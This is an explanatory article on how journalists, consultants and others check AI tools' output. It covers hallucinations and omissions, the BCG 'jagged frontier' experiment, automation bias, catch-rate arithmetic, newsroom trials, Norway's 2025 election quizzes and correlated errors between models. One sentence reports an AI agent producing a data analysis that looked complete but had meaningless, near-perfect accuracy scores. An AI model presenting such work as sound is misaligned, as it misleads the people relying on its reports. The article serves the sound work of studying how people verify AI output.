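# How journalists and other professionals check the AI tools they use

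## What checking an AI tool's work involves

Checking an AI tool's work means comparing its output with something that does not depend on the tool, such as a source document, a database, or the knowledge of the person who will sign the result. Journalists, lawyers, doctors, analysts and programmers now do this routinely. They mostly check tools built on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which generates text from patterns in its training text. Many workplaces have a formal "human in the loop" rule, which requires a person to review or approve an AI tool's output before it takes effect. The rule does not establish what that person should look at or how likely they are to find errors.

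Suppose a reporter has written 900 words on a town council's decision to close two schools, and asks a language model for a three-sentence summary to run above the article. She checks the summary against her article. The second sentence gives the vote as 8 to 4, but in her article it was 7 to 4, with one abstention. This is a false statement, something in the output that the source does not support (researchers also call it an error of commission). The third sentence quotes the mayor saying something that is not in her article. An invented quotation like this is a hallucination, a false statement that a language model produces in fluent, plausible form. The summary also leaves out the parents' plan to challenge the closures in court, which was the reason her editor wanted the story. This is an omission, something that belongs in the output and is missing from it.

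### What is wrong and what is missing

The reporter could find the wrong vote by checking whether the article supports each claim in the summary. The summary's three sentences contain perhaps eight claims. A colleague who has never heard of the town could do the same check using only the two texts. The work grows with the length of the summary, which is meant to be short.

The three-sentence summary read smoothly, and nothing in it pointed to the parents' court challenge. A colleague who checked it claim by claim would find every claim correct and still miss the omission. To find an omission, a checker has to go through the 900-word original and decide whether each fact belongs in the summary. That takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. It also takes judgement, because most omissions are appropriate.

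The reporter could do this because she knew the story. Someone who didn't write the article could do nearly as well with a separate list of the facts that any summary of it must contain. The list should preferably be written before reading the tool's version, because a smooth summary makes the facts it includes seem like the obvious ones to choose. A doctor who edits an AI-drafted visit note can also check it from memory while the visit is still fresh.

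### Learning what a tool can do, task by task

After a few weeks of checking, the reporter may find that her tool corrects spelling so well that a quick glance is enough. Spelling is then a reliable task, which is a kind of task that a given tool does well enough, in a given workplace, for a stated amount of checking to suffice. She may also find that the tool keeps leaving out whatever comes near the end of an article. That would be a blind spot, a kind of error or omission that a tool, or the person checking it, regularly misses. She can't safely assume that either finding applies to another tool, or to another task with the same tool.

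People tend to assume that an AI tool's skill at one task carries over to others, because that is how they judge one another. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, a news article on research by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, gives the example of a friend who fusses over other people's grammar. People conclude that the friend must also be good at constructing sentences, without ever having asked. The researchers argue that people form beliefs about language models in the same way.

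An experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, showed in 2023 how wrong such guesses can be. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and first appeared as a working paper in September 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 758 of the firm's consultants, about 7% of its individual-contributor consulting staff, to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's most capable model), or with GPT-4 and training material on how to prompt it.

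About half of the consultants, 385 people, did up to 18 tasks related to a new shoe for a niche market, including coming up with ideas, segmenting the market, and writing a press release and a memo to staff. The researchers had tested beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to such tasks. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster. Human graders, who did not know which answers came from which group, scored their work 32% higher on average.

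The other 373 got a business case. A company owned several brands, and the consultant had to tell its chief executive which had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes held details that changed how to read it. The researchers designed the case, and adjusted it over several rounds of pretests, so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion even when given the instructions and all the material.

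| Group | Correct recommendation | Coherence score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training material | 60% | 7.3 |

Averaged over the two groups with AI, the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower than in the group without AI. That is a relative drop of about 23%, so the abstract's "19% less likely" understates it. The training material seems to have made the results worse, though the difference between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level.

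Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it hurts a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. They acknowledge that they tested only one case where AI hurts, and they picked it to defeat the tool, so the experiment doesn't show how common such cases are in real consulting. Most of the consultants with GPT-4 still got the answer right. The result is uncomfortable because those who got it wrong were trained people working in their own field, with bonuses partly at stake and the decisive interview notes in front of them. In the reporter's terms, the problem was an omission, since every figure in a recommendation could match the spreadsheet even if the recommendation left out the one fact in the notes that mattered.

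Later research has found no consistent pattern in who gains from AI. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which less experienced workers gained the most, others in which experts did, and others in which AI slowed experts down or lowered the quality of their work. In one of these, open-source developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite similarly conflicting results. With AI help, weaker law students did much better on exams while stronger ones did worse, but among small-business owners in Kenya, strong performers benefited from AI advice and weak ones did worse.

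The GPT-4 of spring 2023 is long out of date, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out, so their percentages no longer describe current tools. It is still hard to tell which tasks fall inside the frontier. Ma and colleagues used a 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as an agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a database or a code editor. From a single prompt, it produced a data analysis that looked complete but had meaningless, near-perfect accuracy scores. A list of reliable tasks therefore needs a date and a model name, and somebody has to redo it when the model changes.

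### Why fluent wording is a poor guide

For the coherence scores in the table, graders who didn't know which brand was the right answer rated how clear, persuasive and well argued each recommendation was. The group with the most wrong answers wrote the most convincing recommendations. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that even among consultants who had picked the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 argued their case better than those without.

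A writer who hasn't understood a council vote will often describe it in a vague or awkward sentence, and editors learn to check such sentences. A language model's sentence about the vote is likely to be equally smooth whether the vote count is right or wrong, so its style gives editors little help in finding errors.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, measured how well people can tell from the wording alone whether a model's answer is correct. The researchers showed 301 people in the United States exam and trivia questions, each with an answer and an explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. For comparison, they computed the models' confidence, which is the probability a model internally assigns to its answer and which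 users normally never see.

The study measured discrimination as how often a correct answer gets a higher rating than an incorrect one when one of each is picked at random. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. On the exam questions, they also consistently overestimated the models' accuracy.

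Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People did get better at this when the explanation opened with words that matched the model's internal confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure"). Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, however, because when they distrusted the model's answer they had no alternative to offer. Across the exam-question experiments, participants who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

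The participants were laypeople, the models were fairly old, and the researchers had chosen questions that the models got wrong between a third and half of the time. Participants in the trivia experiments were also told not to look anything up. A reporter with her article open on the screen is much better placed to spot errors, but only if she checks the summary against the article instead of accepting it because it sounds right.

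### How many errors are left

The catch rate is the share of a tool's errors that the person checking finds before anyone uses the work. The remaining errors are those still in the work after the check, and the two are connected by simple arithmetic:

**remaining errors = errors made × (1 − catch rate)**

In an invented example, a tool makes 10 errors in 100 texts and an alert editor catches 80% of them, so 2 reach readers. The office then buys a better tool that makes only 2 errors in 100 texts. The editor, who now goes days without finding anything, reads faster and catches only 30% of the errors, so an average of 1.4 reach readers. The new tool makes 80% fewer errors, but readers see only 30% fewer because the editor has become less attentive.

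A smaller improvement in the tool can leave the office worse off if staff also catch a smaller share of the errors. If the new tool makes 5 errors in 100 texts and staff still catch 80% of them, 1 error reaches readers. If they catch only 60%, 2 errors reach readers, the same as with the old tool. Below 60%, more errors reach readers than before.

The 30% above is made up, and the actual drop in attention has to be measured, but it is well established that attention can drop. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. Psychologists were already studying it in the 1990s, and researchers have since measured it among doctors who read scans with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues connect their consultants' losses to this research, and use the phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" to describe how people come to rely on a tool that usually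 performs well.

The catch rate can also fall gradually through deskilling, the loss of a skill that comes from handing the task to a machine. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites Bainbridge's argument about industrial automation, made in "Ironies of Automation", that a machine that takes over the routine cases leaves people with the exceptions but without the practice they need to handle them. An editor who has not written a summary in two years may be slower to notice what a summary lacks.

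A single catch rate can also hide which kinds of errors a checker misses. Suppose 6 of the 10 errors in the example are false statements and 4 are omissions. The editor starts from the summaries and checks their statements against the articles, and she finds 5 of the false statements and 1 of the omissions. Her catch rate is 60% overall but only 25% for omissions. The formula also assumes that checkers add no errors of their own, but the people who overrode the models in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues clearly did.

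Measuring what share of errors checkers catch is also hard. An office that logs its corrections knows how many errors it caught, but the catch rate also depends on how many it missed. To estimate the rate, the office has to have the same texts checked a second time, independently, or plant errors on purpose and see how many are found.

### How often people say they check

A survey by Lee and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, gives an idea of how common checking is. The researchers asked 319 people who use generative AI at work at least weekly for real examples of how they use it, and kept 936 examples. Participants reported some critical thinking in 555 of these, or 59%. That category is wider than checking, since it also includes things like rewriting a prompt.

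Of the 319 people, 114 described comparing output with outside sources. One nurse, for example, checked an AI-written leaflet for diabetes patients against her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 described looking up the sources that the tool had cited. Between them, a few people checked for both parts of the reporter's problem. One made sure that a summary was "properly taking all info into account", and another looked for irrelevant material that the tool had added.

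People who were more confident that AI could do a task reported less critical thinking. Each one-point increase in that confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting it. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to judge the output, reported more. The first finding fits the story of the inattentive editor, but it is a correlation, and some of the reduced checking may be sensible, since people should check less where a tool is reliable. Other reasons participants gave for not thinking critically are harder to defend. Forty-four mentioned lack of time, including a sales representative with a daily quota, and 58 said they had trouble inspecting the answers, for instance because they didn't know the subject well enough.

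For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 members of the general public in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said always, and 24% said rarely or never. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources, usually through a search engine or a website. Some had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool.

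Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues worry about this habit because it misses errors that are hard to spot. The reporter's 8-to-4 vote, for example, would not have looked suspicious.

Both surveys rely on self-report. Lee and colleagues also showed participants examples of critical thinking before asking about it, which may have helped them remember more of it. Neither team observed people checking, so neither survey measures what share of errors people catch. A respondent who glances at a link and one who reads the whole source both count as people who check.

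## How journalists find out by trial which tasks a tool can do

Journalists have mostly learned what AI tools are good for by trying them on their own work. In The Markup's *I Used ChatGPT as a Reporting Assistant. It Didn’t Go Well* (2024), a reporter found that ChatGPT failed to follow basic instructions about sources and citations but was quite good at helping write code. Someone who knew only about its help with code might have wrongly trusted it with citations.

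### "Controlled change" in Dutch newsrooms

For *On Controlled Change* (2025), Dodds, Yeung and colleagues interviewed 13 people at Dutch news organisations, including reporters, editors-in-chief and innovation managers. The interviews took place between May and August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, and lasted 34 minutes on average. ChatGPT is the tool the interviewees mention by name, but they don't specify a version. GPT-4 was a few months old at the time.

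The researchers identify three ways these journalists tried to keep control of the new tools. They wrote guidelines and expected to revise them. One editor called the newsroom's protocol a "living document", because people might think differently about parts of it six months later. They also experimented to see whether they needed a tool and whether it fitted their work. In one newsroom, staff gave the IT department a list of things they wanted AI to do, and small groups met to write prompts together. Finally, they assessed what the tools could and couldn't do, and decided which work should stay with people.

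Journalists found that AI tools could do some tasks easily. One journalist found automatic transcription very fast and thought it was more accurate than transcribing by hand. The same journalist pasted in links to get a quick recap of the previous night in Ukraine, and asked ChatGPT for article ideas about a year of war there. It gave ten ideas, but not all of them were useful. A data editor would have been happy for AI to test alternative headlines on 30 articles instead of the 15 that staff handled manually.

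A technology journalist objected to giving a model a 30-page report to summarise. He expected mistakes, and he also thought that reading the report was his job: "I get paid for thinking and critically reviewing documents." A newsroom could accommodate both his view and the Ukraine recaps with a rule on what kind of material journalists may have summarised. Dodds and colleagues report no error counts for either task, so we can't tell whether the recaps deserved the trust they got.

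The term "controlled change" comes from an editor-in-chief who expected AI to support journalism without changing it enormously. Dodds and colleagues use it to mean that journalists set the terms on which they use AI and supervise the results, rather than accepting it passively or rejecting it. This seems a fair description of what these newsrooms were aiming for. It is harder to say whether they achieved it, because interviews record what people say they do, and several interviewees were managers, who would naturally describe the change as controlled.

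For an earlier study, *A Question of Design* (2022), Gutierrez Lopez, Porlezza and colleagues shadowed five BBC journalists and interviewed journalists and the technologists who built tools for them. They did this work between September 2019 and April 2020. The journalists were generally open to trying AI tools, but the technologists struggled to fit the tools into the journalists' routines. The researchers could easily have missed this difficulty if they had only interviewed willing journalists.

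Others doubt that newsrooms are in control. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *FAccT-Checked*, reviewed 209 records, mostly from research on journalism and on how people work with computers. They argue that editorial judgement gradually passes to language models without anyone deciding that it should, because the models' suggestions are already in the workflow and sound like the newsroom's own voice, and people defer to them. Their review is interpretive and they don't claim it is definitive, but it describes a process that the people involved might not notice and so wouldn't mention in an interview. The Norwegian election quizzes made with AI in 2025 also raise doubts about whether newsrooms control these changes.

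It also matters who is in control. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *How Journalists Can Make AI Work for Them* describes disputes at news organisations from the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* to the Associated Press, in which reporters passionately disagreed with managers who insisted on the value of AI. Reporters may feel they are being ordered to use a tool when their manager thinks it is being carefully tested.

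### Local reporters and their expectations

For *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, Cifliku and Heuer (2026) interviewed 21 local and regional journalists in western Germany between June and August 2025, two years after the Dutch interviews. The researchers were interested in people without technical expertise, and the participants had 19 years of experience on average. The researchers asked each participant how they would report on local crime using hundreds of police press releases published online, first without AI and then with it. Participants also watched scripted videos of two prototype tools that collected such releases and turned them into tables, charts and maps.

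The participants used AI mainly for text in their daily work. Ten mentioned summaries, eight brainstorming and six transcription. Others had it translate, proofread or suggest headlines. ChatGPT wrote headlines for one reporter, and his colleagues kept praising them. It is the only chatbot named in the study, again without a version.

They wanted to keep interviewing people, cultivating sources and judging what a fact means locally. One used AI only to get a first impression at the start of an investigation, then put his questions to people. Three said they didn't trust it to check facts, though most could imagine using it to compare sources. Two said most AI summaries contained factual errors that took time to fix. Several described what one called an "efficiency trap", where checking the output takes more work than the tool saves, so a task can fail a trial even if the reporter catches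 every error.

The study's title quotes the man with the popular headlines. The quote is his opinion of other journalists, and the study didn't test whether he was right. But the interviews do contain signs of high expectations. One participant said they would trust the machine without seeing its individual steps, much as people trust a laptop without knowing how it works. All 21 participants considered the prototypes an advantage, although they had only watched videos of them.

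Cifliku and Heuer are more concerned that local journalists use AI too little, particularly for data. A lack of practice can cause both problems. The researchers cite earlier work by Møller and colleagues, in which journalists with technical roles had more realistic views of AI than others who hyped its potential. Most of the German journalists couldn't easily get such practice because their IT departments prohibited unapproved outside tools.

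Practice alone wouldn't be enough for the crime map, because trial and error works only if somebody can recognise the errors. One participant had trouble sorting a table in Excel, and others said they would avoid the task altogether. A reporter who can't tell whether a map has counted the same burglary twice could use the tool for a year without learning whether its maps are accurate.

### Learning to edit a script-writing tool

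For *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) set up a small newsroom, where they could watch journalism students learn which tasks an AI tool could do. For 14 weeks, five students turned written news articles into short TikTok videos, with a researcher as their editor. Their tool, ReelFramer, used GPT-4 to propose characters and a premise and to draft a script, and DALL-E 2, an image generator, to produce storyboards.

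The students made 26 videos, 20 of them with the tool, and the editor published 16. The students soon relied on the tool's suggestions for characters and premise, which were usually accurate. They consistently reported rewriting about half the text of each script it produced, for accuracy and clarity. Nobody used its storyboards, because the students could already picture how to film the story.

Even after this rewriting, the editor found 15 major problems in the first versions, which required reshooting the whole video, and 19 minor ones. She traced 11 of the major and 15 of the minor problems to the AI. She counted an error as the AI's if it was in the AI's draft, even though a student should have caught it. Most scripts began as AI drafts, so a high share was to be expected. The most common major problem was a relentlessly positive tone, which clashed with stories about homelessness and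 made lighter stories sound like advertisements. The minor problems included odd phrases such as "a little bird told me", which is a poor way to attribute news.

The students had filmed themselves saying these lines. When the editor asked why they had kept them, the students typically answered that the lines had seemed OK. This is direct evidence of the deference that Sorrentino and colleagues describe, in people who were editing heavily at the time.

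In the summer of 2024, two professional television journalists tried the tool for four weeks and made three videos each. They accepted the same kinds of errors. One script had a character offer to start "training my own railings", and the editor asked whether this was a local expression. "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing," the journalist replied. Wang and colleagues suggest that the journalists treated the AI as the expert because they were new to this kind of video. That may explain why they accepted scripts that were too long or had too few facts, but it explains less well why one of them accepted the phrase about railings.

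The first version of each video needed the following changes:

| Creator | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 | Video 5 | Video 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | major | minor | minor | minor | none | none |
| Student 2 | major | minor | major | major | major | minor |
| Student 3 | major | minor | minor | major | – | – |
| Student 4 | major | minor | major | minor | minor | none |
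| Student 5 | major | major | major | minor | – | – |
| Professional 1 | major | minor | none | – | – | – |
| Professional 2 | minor | major | none | – | – | – |

All five students had to reshoot their first video completely, and only one had to reshoot the last. The editor noticed that at some point they could anticipate what the tool would suggest. But student 2 was still reshooting whole videos at the fifth attempt, and student 5 made his last three without the tool, so those three provide little evidence about learning to use it.

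It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from using the tool. The students met the editor weekly to discuss every video, and in week 10 they received a report based on interviews with 42 viewers. The professionals improved almost as soon as the editor pointed out what to correct. Without her, the creators might have kept publishing the tool's phrases, since they hadn't noticed anything wrong with them. The videos' 500,000 views don't show how much using the tool helped either. The most popular video was about domestic abuse, and a student wrote the script herself after rejecting the tool's jokey versions.

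### Turning a trial into a rule

A newsroom can turn these experiences into a procedure. A reporter tries the tool on material she already knows, writes down how it fails, and agrees on a rule with her colleagues. They repeat the trial when the model changes.

Journalists can spot a tool's errors by testing it on material they already know. The reporter with the story about school closures could have the tool summarise 20 of her old articles, then compare the summaries with the articles and her memory of them. Some journalists routinely check in this way. In CJR's *How We’re Using AI* (2025), a collection of accounts in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Khari Johnson of CalMatters says he uses AI to transcribe interviews but always listens back to the recording. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, uses AI to check his own writing. He uploads sections of his book with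 the interview transcripts and asks the AI whether the text matches what his sources said. Since he wrote the text, he is well placed to judge any discrepancy the AI flags.

The notes on failures need to be specific. CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) reports that some tools were good enough for summarising meetings but that the results for research were "a disaster". Even "summarising meetings" was too broad a category. According to Gateway Journalism Review's *As AI in journalism takes root, safeguards and training are needed*, the team behind the test, led by Hilke Schellmann of New York University, found that short summaries were accurate but long ones, of three to four pages, were surprisingly poor. A reporter who had tried only short summaries and noted "good at meetings" would have misled anyone who relied on that note for longer ones.

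Newsroom guidelines are the obvious place to record such findings, but few seem to serve this purpose. CJR describes them as typically abstract and broad, with little bearing on a journalist's daily work. A rule that tells staff to use AI responsibly doesn't tell the next reporter about the four-page summaries. The German journalists shared their best prompts within their teams, which preserves what worked but not necessarily what failed. A more useful entry, for an invented newsroom, might look like this:

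> In March, we had the tool write summaries of up to one page for 20 council meetings we had covered, and we noted the model name and version. The summaries got no votes wrong, but 6 of the 20 left out the public comments. Reporters may use the tool for summaries of this length if they attended the meeting, and they must check the comments against the recording. Longer summaries are not allowed.

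An entry like this takes time to produce, and many local papers couldn't spare the staff. Newspack's *What The Beacon learned after a year of testing AI* describes how The Beacon, a nonprofit newsroom in Kansas City, spent a year testing tools that search public meeting transcripts for story ideas.

Some rules are based on principle and wouldn't change if the tools improved. Emilia David, who covers AI for VentureBeat, has ChatGPT summarise research papers and suggest headlines but refuses to let it write her stories, because she thinks readers deserve to hear the news from a person. Jason Koebler of 404 Media, by contrast, tried AI for complex public records requests and for going through large documents and wasn't impressed, but he could imagine using it if it became more trustworthy. A newsroom should record whether each rule is based on principle or on test results, so that staff know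 which rules to test again.

### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose the reporter finds no failures at all in her 20 summaries. If the tool fails at a rate *p*, the chance that any one summary is fine is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 20 are fine is (1 − *p*)²⁰. With a true failure rate of 10%, she would still have a 12% chance of a clean run. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

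**(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05**

**1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861**

***p* ≈ 0.139, or about 14%**

So after 20 summaries without a failure, she can say with 95% confidence only that the tool fails less than about 14% of the time. The real rate may be far lower, but a newsroom that runs 50 summaries a week could be getting seven bad ones. She would need 59 trials in a row without a failure to lower the limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. After a single successful trial, she could say only that the tool fails less than 95% of the time.

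The calculation also assumes that her test articles resemble the ones the newsroom will use later, and that she notices every failure. If she notices only 60% of them, the limit rises from 14% to about 23%. The railings suggest that missed failures are a real concern.

Journalists need far fewer trials to discover a tool's blind spot than to establish that it does a task reliably. Four of the 11 major problems that the editor traced to ReelFramer's AI involved the same over-positive tone, and a handful of videos was enough to show what to look for. The few trials that most reporters can manage are therefore more useful for finding what to check than for deciding what can go unchecked.

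Both kinds of lesson can stop being true when the model changes. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat their trial with a newer model, so nobody knows whether a successor to GPT-4 in the same tool would still write advertisements. The tool might look the same, and students who had learned to delete puns might keep looking for puns while the new model left out facts. A reporter could run the old 20 articles through the new model to see whether the known failures had gone, but she would also need to try some recent articles and read the results as if she had never used the tool before.

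## Norwegian election quizzes made with AI in 2025

Four Norwegian newsrooms used generative AI on their election quizzes for the first time in 2025, so the journalists had to learn what the tools could do while making something that millions of people would use. *The GenAI Catch-22* (Reisjå and Løvlie, 2026) covers the work at NRK and TV2, the country's main public broadcasters, and at VG and Dagbladet, its two largest tabloids. It is based on 13 interviews with nine people between January and November 2025. Four were managers responsible for AI, who each gave one interview before the parliamentary election on 8 September and one after. The other five were journalists who worked on the quizzes and a guide to the parties.

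A party selection quiz asks voters where they stand on political issues, then shows which parties agree with them most. To make one, a journalist has to work out each party's position on each issue, largely from the party programmes. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a similar quiz from a federal agency, had 38 statements in 2025, according to *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025). A Norwegian quiz of that length would need 342 positions to cover just the nine parties that won seats, although 22 ran.

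Voters completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times, VG's 2.2 million times and TV2's 918,000 times. Dagbladet gave no figure. Those three figures add up to about 6 million in an election with 3.2 million votes, so many people must have taken more than one quiz or repeated the same one. An error in a party's listed position can change the result of everyone who takes the quiz, and few will notice, because they mostly see how well each party matches their answers.

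### How the quiz makers checked

The quiz makers at TV2, Dagbladet and VG had never made such a quiz before and had little experience in political journalism. The study names the products they used but not the model versions.

| Newsroom | Quiz maker | AI tools | Main uses | Way of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV2 | Student intern, first quiz | Valgvenn (internal), NotebookLM | Finding party positions, summarising | Followed up when an answer looked wrong |
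| Dagbladet | Journalist, first quiz | Claude, ChatGPT | Finding and summarising positions, placing parties on a scale, looking for missing topics | Compared the two systems and checked facts where they differed |
| VG | Journalist, first quiz | ChatGPT | Ideas for questions, simpler language | No method reported |
| NRK | Experienced quiz maker | NRK-GPT (internal) | Finding party positions, translating his own text | Corrected the output, then gave the tool up |

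TV2's intern had political experience from outside journalism. She understood that she got the job because the experienced political reporters had other priorities. TV2 trained her to assess AI output critically and gave her two tools that could answer questions about the party programmes. She preferred Google's NotebookLM because it showed clearly where in the programmes its answers came from.

She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong to her, but not consistently when it looked right. "In the end we had four or five errors" in the quiz, she told Reisjå and Løvlie. She put these down to her own failure to check things properly or to errors of definition. Kelley and colleagues worried about this uneven checking in their survey of the American public.

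With NotebookLM's references, the intern might have needed only a couple of minutes to verify each position, but at two minutes each, 342 positions take more than 11 hours. She said she would have preferred to do the work by hand if she had had the time. The four or five errors she knew about would be a low error rate, below 2%, but nobody checked the whole quiz again, so there may have been others.

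NRK's quiz maker was the most experienced of the group and ended up using AI the least. NRK had decided early on to include more parties and questions than in previous years because it expected AI to make the work more efficient. The quiz maker then found that the tool made errors, some serious, and that correcting its suggestions took longer than doing the work himself. He stopped using it and had to make the larger quiz without the help he had counted on, which he called "an insane amount of work".

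He may have found more errors because he knew more, but he also had a different tool and a bigger quiz, and NRK-GPT may have been worse at the task than NotebookLM. The comparison still suggests that a newsroom should try a tool on a few dozen questions before it promises a longer quiz.

### The phrase "working capital"

One of the intern's AI-generated questions contained the phrase "working capital". In English-language accounting, this is a neutral term for a company's current assets minus its current liabilities. In Norwegian politics, *arbeidende kapital* is used in a long dispute over the wealth tax, which individuals pay on their net assets above a threshold. The think tank Civita explains in *Eierbeskatningen i 2025* (2025) that the phrase refers to shares and business assets that people own personally.

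People who want to abolish the tax on such assets like the phrase because it suggests that the money creates jobs. In 2012, four members of parliament from the Progress Party proposed abolishing the tax on these assets. In the finance committee's report, Stortinget's *Innst. 281 S (2011–2012)* (2012), the Labour-led majority wrote of "so-called" working capital and argued that it was hard to separate from other capital. The Liberal Party's member wanted to phase out the whole wealth tax but also considered the distinction artificial. The employers' federation NHO was still using the phrase at the time of the 2025 election, in *Privat eierskap og skatt* (2025), a paper that argues for lower taxes on owners.

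A reader who doesn't know this history would probably take "working capital" for a technical term. The question contained no false statement, but the quiz had adopted one side's wording as its own. The intern said that she was "not very good at economic policy", and that AI typically overlooks such things. Comparing the question with the party programmes might not have revealed the problem either, because parties that oppose the tax could well use the phrase themselves.

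Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found many slips of this kind when they tested AI tools on a typical reporting task in July and August 2025. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM questions about a set of up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers on the proposed TikTok ban in the United States. ChatGPT and Gemini each made unsupported statements in 40% of their answers, and NotebookLM did so in 2 of 15. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they dropped the attribution, so that a senator's opinion about TikTok was presented as fact. The percentages are rough because there were only 40 answers and one researcher classified them all. Hagar and colleagues recommend checking who made each claim as well as whether the documents support it.

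An economics journalist at TV2 noticed the phrase when the intern sent the quiz around for feedback. The journalist told her that opponents of the wealth tax use the term as an argument, and she took it out. Four or five other errors apparently remained after the feedback. This is understandable, because an economics journalist can recognise a loaded phrase at a glance but would have to look up a party's position to know that the quiz had it wrong.

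Reisjå and Løvlie identify three conditions that made this catch possible, and they think AI could weaken all of them. The economics journalist had time to read the quiz, the intern trusted the colleague's judgement, and the newsroom employed someone who knew the subject. Time is the most obviously at risk, since newsrooms adopt AI largely to produce more in less time.

Trust could suffer because journalists don't always know how their colleagues work. Dagbladet's quiz maker said colleagues had checked his quiz before publication, but he didn't know whether they had used AI. If a colleague had pasted the quiz into one of the systems that helped make it, the check might have repeated the original errors, and both journalists would have believed that a person had reviewed the work. There is no evidence that this happened. The newsroom could rule it out by asking whoever checks a quiz to note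 what they compared it with.

### Asking two AI systems the same question

Dagbladet's quiz maker had a more systematic method than the intern. He had read most of the party programmes but couldn't remember every word, so he put his questions to two AI systems, compared their suggestions, and double-checked the facts where the answers didn't match. He could therefore see where to check even when neither answer seemed suspicious, but not when both systems gave the same wrong answer.

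How much that matters depends on how often the systems make the same errors. Suppose a journalist asks two systems for 1,000 party positions, each either "for" or "against", and each system gets 100 wrong. The journalist looks up every disagreement in the party programmes and always finds the right answer. If the systems' errors are independent, the second will be wrong on 10% of the first's 100 errors, so 10 errors will go uncorrected. If they share half their errors, 50 will.

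| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems right | 810 | 850 |
| Systems disagree | 180 | 100 |
| Both systems wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Errors left after the check | 1% | 5% |

The check is still worth doing when the systems share half their errors, because one system alone would have left 10% of the positions wrong. But the journalist catches only half of the first system's errors instead of 90%. Worse, the systems disagree less often, so the journalist has fewer answers to look up and may well conclude that the tools are doing better.

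The same calculation works for other amounts of overlap. If each system has an error rate *e*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ* (0 if they are independent, 1 if the systems always fail together), then

**share of answers on which both are wrong = *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)**

With *e* = 0.1, the result is 1% for *ρ* = 0, 5% for *ρ* ≈ 0.44, and 10% for *ρ* = 1, where the second system is useless as a check.

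When a quiz has more than two possible answers, such as "for", "against", "partly" and "no position", two systems that are both wrong may still disagree, which would alert the journalist. The error stays hidden only if both choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. In a dataset of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and more answer options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

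These percentages apply only to questions that both models got wrong, so they don't mean that a comparison misses 60% of all errors. If both models are wrong on 5% of the positions and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the comparison will miss errors on 3% of all positions.

Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company tend to share more errors, which makes Dagbladet's choice of Claude and ChatGPT sensible. TV2's two tools would have been a weaker pair, since Valgvenn ran partly on Google's technology and NotebookLM is made by Google. But more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A newsroom that upgrades both its systems may therefore have fewer errors overall but could miss a larger share of them when it compares the answers.

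Newer models still have this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Dagbladet's quiz maker didn't take a vote, though, so his method is better than one might expect from the Colombian result. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A lawyer who looked up every question on which the models disagreed could therefore have missed at most 1.6% of them, although with 15 models there might be a great many to look up. Disagreement between AI systems is much more useful to someone who can check the source than to someone who has to guess which system is right.

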